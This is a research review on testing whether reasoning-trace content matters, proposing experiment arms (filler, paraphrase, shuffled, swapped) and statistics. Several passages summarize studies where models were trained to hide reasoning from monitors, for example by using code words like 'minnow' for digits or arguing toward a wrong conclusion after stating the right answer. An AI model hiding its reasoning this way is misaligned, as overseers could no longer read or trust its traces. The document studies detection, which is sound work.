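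In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) use a test like that of Bachmann and colleagues. They give a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's trace and see whether it can finish the problem, instead of asking a judge whether the trace looks readable. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, GPQA science questions and logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, neither of which was trained to write reasoning traces.

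The main score is the weaker models' average accuracy across all the lengths at which the traces were cut. It covers only problems that every stronger model had solved, so no model benefits from easier questions. The table ranks the traces by this score and gives each stronger model's own accuracy.

| Rank | Model that wrote the traces | Its own accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% |
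| 2 | OpenReasoning-32B | 58% |
| 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% |
| 4 | QwQ-32B | 51% |
| 5 | Qwen3-8B | 57% |
| 6 | Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| 7 | Gemma-3-12B | 49% |
| 8 | Gemma-3-27B | 53% |
| 9 | GPT-OSS-20B | 76% |
| 10 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% |
| 11 | GPT-OSS-120B | 81% |
| 12 | Magistral-Small | 62% |

Roytburg and colleagues write in their abstract that the best-performing models rank lowest. GPT-OSS-120B does rank near the bottom, but two of the four most accurate models, Kimi and R1, rank first and third. The researchers report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and usefulness to weaker models, but the correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17.

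Longer traces tended to help more, though the ranking stayed similar after controlling for length. It also stayed similar when Roytburg and colleagues counted only the parts of the traces before the correct answer first appeared, so the weaker models weren't just copying the answer.

QwQ ranked fourth even though GPT-4o had repeatedly graded its traces as illegible, so small models can evidently make good use of many of them. This doesn't show that they can use the worst passages, because the comparison included only problems that all 12 models solved. Those tend to be easier questions, on which QwQ tends to be more legible. GPT-OSS-120B's traces, by contrast, are concise but don't help weaker models much. A trace can be hard to follow because it leaves out steps, even if every sentence is normal English.

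In another test, Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether a trace's answer was correct. In mathematics, the weak models were more accurate for models whose traces had scored well in the first test. On GPQA, this relationship disappeared after controlling for length, probably because the weak models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the claims.

All 12 models date from 2025, and the tests used no human readers. Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. A summary can be readable even if the original trace is not.

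## How to test whether the content of reasoning tokens matters

Most experiments on this question compare only two or three kinds of text, so their results usually fit more than one explanation. A better experiment would give one model the same problems eight times, each time with different text between the question and the answer. These eight versions are the experiment's arms.

The systems of equations that Brauer and colleagues used would suit this experiment because researchers can calculate every intermediate value in advance. In the earlier example, bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The intermediate values are 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. Researchers would first collect the model's own traces and remove the final subtraction so that the model can't copy the answer. They would then prepare the other arms of the experiment.

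| Arm | Text between question and answer |
| --- | --- |
| No tokens | |
| Filler | . . . . . . . . . . . . |
| Own trace | cad = 2 × 50 − 21 = 79 marinade. 2 × 79 = 158. |
| Paraphrased | Double 50 less 21 makes cad 79, and twice that is 158. |
| Shuffled | 158 × = marinade 79 2 . cad 50 = 21 − 2 = 79 × . |
| Nonsense removed | cad = 2 × 50 − 21 = 79. 2 × 79 = 158. |
| Values altered | cad = 2 × 50 − 21 = 84 marinade. 2 × 84 = 168. |
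| Swapped | lum = 3 × 12 + 5 = 41. 4 × 41 = 164. |

The word "marinade" in the filler stands for the nonsense that some models write after reinforcement learning. The filler must be the same length for every problem, and that length can stay close to the length of the real reasoning traces if all the problems have the same number of equations.

### What each explanation predicts

A reasoning trace could improve a model's answers in four ways. It may carry results in its ordinary meaning (content), give the network more positions for computation, act as a cue, or carry results in a way that a reader would miss (a private code), such as through the choice between "so" and "therefore". In the table, "full" means as accurate as with the model's own trace, and "none" means no better than with no tokens.

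| Arm | Content | Extra positions | Cue | Private code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tokens | None | None | None | None |
| Filler | None | Full | Little or none | None |
| Own trace | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Paraphrased | Full | Full | Full | None |
| Shuffled | Part | Full | Part | None, if the code depends on order |
| Nonsense removed | Full | Slightly less | Full | Less, if the nonsense holds the code |
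| Values altered | Answer changes to 139 | Full | Full | Full, unless the numbers hold the code |
| Swapped | None, or worse | Full | Full | None, or worse |

No single arm settles the matter, but for any two explanations there is a pair of arms on which they disagree.

| Explanations | Arms to compare | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content or positions | Own trace and filler | Content: own trace much better. Positions: no difference |
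| Content or cue | Own trace and altered values | Content: answer follows the altered value. Cue: no change |
| Content or code | Own trace and paraphrase | Content: no difference. Code: paraphrase worse |
| Positions or cue | Filler and swapped trace | Positions: no difference. Cue: swapped trace better |
| Positions or code | No tokens and filler | Positions: filler better. Code: no difference |
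| Cue or code | No tokens and swapped trace | Cue: swapped trace better. Code: no gain |

Shuffling the reasoning shows how much the order of its content matters. Removing the nonsense helps locate a code. If paraphrasing lowers accuracy but removing the nonsense doesn't, any code is probably in the ordinary words.

Several explanations can be partly right, and then most scores will fall between "none" and "full".

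The comparison between filler and a swapped trace needs the most care. A swapped trace contains wrong numbers, which could cancel out its benefit as a cue, so researchers should check how often the model's wrong answers contain those numbers. Filler dots might also act as a cue. Adding a condition with a single filler token would help separate that effect from the effect of extra computation, since one token adds almost no room for computation.

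*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* shows why a test that deletes a reasoning trace should also try replacing it with a random token. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B to answer two questions in one response and penalised it for discussing the second question in its first trace. Deleting the first trace lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing the whole trace with one random token restored the accuracy. The model therefore needed only something in that position, so the drop was not evidence of hidden work on the second question.

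The same paper shows how hard it can be to find a private code. In another run, training rewarded Qwen for traces that led the original model to a wrong answer. Qwen learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and argue for a wrong conclusion, but still give the early answer at the end. A paraphrase that kept "wait" would preserve this signal, but changing the early answer could expose it.

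### Choosing the model and the problems

The model should have open weights, so that researchers can change its activations, and its answers should improve with both filler and ordinary traces. Kimi K2.5 would suit most of the arms, since it was trained to reason in writing and gains from filler on systems of equations. QwQ-32B would suit the nonsense arm better.

The test must also use tasks on which a reasoning trace greatly improves accuracy, so that there is room for the arms to differ. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026) used three tasks on which Qwen3-4B scored 15% to 18% without a trace and 92.5% to 100% with one. A somewhat higher baseline would be safer for the filler arm, because filler often fails to help models that can solve almost none of the problems unaided.

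The test should include problems that require a chain of dependent steps and problems that split into independent parts. Filler tokens add positions but no serial depth. If the extra positions explain the uplift from reasoning, filler could recover most of it on problems with independent parts, but should recover less as the chain of dependent steps gets longer. If content explains the uplift, the model's own trace should keep its advantage on long chains.

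Counting operations isn't enough to separate these two kinds of problem. The iGSM arithmetic problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* come with a dependency graph, in which a quantity with t direct inputs counts as

operations = max(1, t − 1).

Four given numbers and their sum count as seven operations, four for the numbers and three for the additions. A chain of seven quantities also counts as seven operations. The network can read the four numbers at once and add them in parallel, but each quantity in the chain depends on the one before. The graph lets researchers match problems on the number of operations and vary only the length of the longest chain.

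Researchers should choose the set of problems before they see any results. If they keep only problems that the model solved with its own reasoning trace, accuracy in that condition starts at 100%, partly because of lucky answers, and every other condition looks worse by comparison.

### Supplying text or letting the model write it

In the main experiment, the researchers would insert the text themselves and make the model answer immediately, so that it can't repair the text by reasoning further. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open models in seven ways, including adding random characters, a false step and the opening of an unrelated trace, but let each model continue reasoning. The models usually recovered, but after some of the irrelevant or misleading edits their traces grew by more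 than 200%. They apparently redid much of the work, so their high accuracy doesn't show that the damaged text was unnecessary.

Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy, even though they compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", and the models then wrote shorter traces. A model that expresses less doubt may also check its work less, which could explain the drop without a private code. Making the model answer immediately removes most of this effect, and researchers can also instruct the paraphraser to keep every expression of doubt.

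A model might detect that someone else wrote part of its trace and treat that part differently. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) studies edits such as paraphrasing the first half, removing the second half and inserting an irrelevant step. A test of whether content matters could include a separate run that asks the model whether its trace has been changed. If accuracy falls only in the conditions where the model detects a change, the strangeness of the text is a likely cause of the drop.

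Letting the model write the altered text would be more natural, but it may not follow the instructions. Discarding the responses that break the format biases the score, as it did in Baherwani and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose a model follows the format on 70% of problems and solves 46% of those. Its accuracy on the full set, had it always complied, could be anywhere between

0.70 × 0.46 = 32% and 0.32 + 0.30 = 62%.

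Researchers should report this range, or at least compare two arms only on problems where the model complied in both. That keeps the comparison fair for those problems, though they may be easier than the rest.

### Training on the altered text

Inserting text into a trained model's reasoning tests what the model already uses, while training on altered text tests what a model can learn to do with it. The results can differ. The maze solvers trained on swapped traces could learn another way to find a path, but an ordinary model given a swapped trace for the first time has not been trained to work with one.

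In a second stage, researchers could fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each kind of text, using new problems, and then repeat the test. If a copy trained on shuffled traces quickly regains its accuracy, the original drop probably came from the model's unfamiliarity with shuffled text. The researchers would also need to train a copy on the same problems with only the answers, because practice could raise accuracy regardless of the text's content.

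### Transplanting activations

Accuracy can't show where in the network the useful computation happens. Brauer and colleagues test this directly by replacing the cached vectors from one problem's filler with those from the filler of another, the donor problem. The method needs only a few hundred pairs of problems. In a test with 409 pairs of systems of equations, the model switched to the donor problem's answer in 4.2% to 8.8% of cases (95% confidence interval). A specific wrong number would rarely appear that often by chance.

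The same method could test a readable trace. Researchers would place the same text after two different questions and move its cached vectors from one run to the other. If the answer shifted towards that of the question the vectors came from, the network must have stored something about that question that the words don't contain. If the answer didn't change, the words would probably account for the trace's effect. Moving vectors between two wordings of the same question would show how much disruption the procedure itself causes.

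### How many problems the experiment needs

Filler sometimes raises accuracy by only a few points. A rise from 45% to 51% is close to the effect of the word "pause" on Opus 4.5 in nested arithmetic. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (the 5% level). The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.84 and 1.96. If each arm uses its own random set of problems, the number of problems per arm is

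n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2499) / 0.06²

≈ 1,083.

Two arms therefore need about 2,170 problems. Halving the difference to three points would roughly quadruple that number.

Using the same problems in both arms is usually much more efficient, because some problems are easy and others hard whatever text comes before the answer. A paired test, such as McNemar's, ignores problems that the model gets right in both arms or wrong in both. It compares the number that change from wrong to right with the number that change from right to wrong. If c is the share of problems that change in either direction and d is the net gain, then approximately

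n = 7.84 × (c − d²) / d².

The table gives the number of problems needed to detect the same six-point rise.

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Problems needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28% | 22% | 1,081 |
| 18% | 12% | 646 |
| 13% | 7% | 428 |
| 8% | 2% | 210 |

The top row approximates the case where success in one arm doesn't predict success in the other. Even then, the paired design needs only one set of about 1,080 problems instead of two. The advantage grows as the arms agree on more problems.

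In Brauer and colleagues' test with two recalled numbers, counting filler corrected 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers. McNemar's test, which compares the paired answers to each question, gave a p-value of about 0.0005. This implies that about 84 answers changed from right to wrong. Treating the same results as two independent groups would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence.

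Randomly sampling the model's words reduces this advantage, because an answer can differ between arms by chance. Researchers can reduce this noise by always taking the most likely token, or by averaging several answers per problem. They should also correct for the number of comparisons. Testing all six pairs of arms at an overall 5% level means testing each at about 0.8%, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.64 and the number of problems needed from 428 to about 660.

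### Three scores for unhealthy reasoning

Liu and colleagues have already combined four of the arms: no trace, the model's own trace, a paraphrase and a swapped trace of the same length from another task. They didn't compare accuracy. For each question they took the answer that the model gave after its own trace, right or wrong, and measured how probable the same answer was in the other arms. If s = −log p, where p is that probability, their three scores are

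necessity = (s_none − s_own) / (s_none + s_own)

paraphrasability = (s_own − s_paraphrase) / (s_own + s_paraphrase)

substantivity = (s_swapped − s_own) / (s_swapped + s_own).

Each score lies between −1 and 1. A necessity score near zero suggests that the model reached its answer before writing the trace and that the trace only justifies it afterward. A clearly negative paraphrasability score suggests that the model encodes information in the trace's wording. If necessity is high but substantivity is near zero, the answer seems to depend on having some text in the trace but not on what the text says, as with filler.

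| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Filler-like | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| After the fact | Near zero | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, to exhibit each problem. They used 5,000 examples for each of three tasks: making a string of bits alternate, calendar arithmetic, and finding the largest island in a grid. The encoded copy learned to replace digits and key terms with code words, such as "minnow" for 1 and "reef" for island in the island task. The filler-like copy learned from another task's traces. The after-the-fact copy had the answer in its prompt and wrote a trace to justify it.

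Each score generally moved in the expected direction for the copy it was meant to detect, compared with a copy trained on normal traces. The results were less clear for encoded reasoning, where the signal peaked early in training and then weakened, especially on the island task. Liu and colleagues also struggled to train the encoded and filler-like copies without losing accuracy, which may explain some of the deviations.

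The encoded copy's average paraphrasability was between −0.02 and −0.05, depending on the paraphraser and its settings, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.06. Many individual scores must therefore have been close to zero, the healthy value. The effect is also small. If the model gave an answer 90% probability after its own trace, a score of −0.05 would mean it gave the same answer 89% probability after the paraphrase.

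This copy may not have relied much on its code. In one published example, the grid contains two 1s, which should be written as two minnows. The trace instead has "a salmon and a tuna", the code words for 2 and 3, but the model still gave the correct area.

The test of filler-like reasoning was also easier than it looks. The substantivity score inserts traces from another task, and only the copy with filler-like reasoning had trained on such traces. That could produce part of the difference between the copies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that removing or replacing a trace can disrupt some models more than others for reasons unrelated to how they reason. Inserting dots would have been a fairer test, since none of the copies had trained on them.

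The scores also don't measure uplift. If removing the trace lowers the probability from 90% to 20%, necessity is 0.88, but a drop from 99% to 90% still gives 0.83. A trace can therefore have high necessity even when the model hardly needed it. Reporting accuracy in each arm alongside the scores would reveal such cases.

### Which arms researchers have combined

Several studies have run part of the full design.

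| Study | Arms | Where the text changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lanham and colleagues | No tokens, filler, own trace, paraphrase, added mistakes | At test time |
| *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* | No tokens, correct, shuffled and swapped traces | In training |
| Von Recum and colleagues | Paraphrase, false step, random characters, opening of an unrelated trace | At test time |
| Liu and colleagues | No tokens, own trace, paraphrase, swapped trace | At test time |

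None of these studies compares filler with a complete swapped trace, which would be the best way to separate the effect of extra token positions from the effect of a cue. The studies also don't test removing only the nonsense words from a trace.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing a direct answer with answers given after the model's own trace, an inserted correct trace, a slightly corrupted one and an irrelevant one of the same length. This would test content well, but without a paraphrased trace it couldn't detect information encoded in the wording, and without filler it couldn't separate the effect of extra token positions from that of a cue. Baherwani and colleagues suggest extending their own experiments by using ordinary reasoning text as filler, which could then be compared with their existing results for dots and counting on the same problems.
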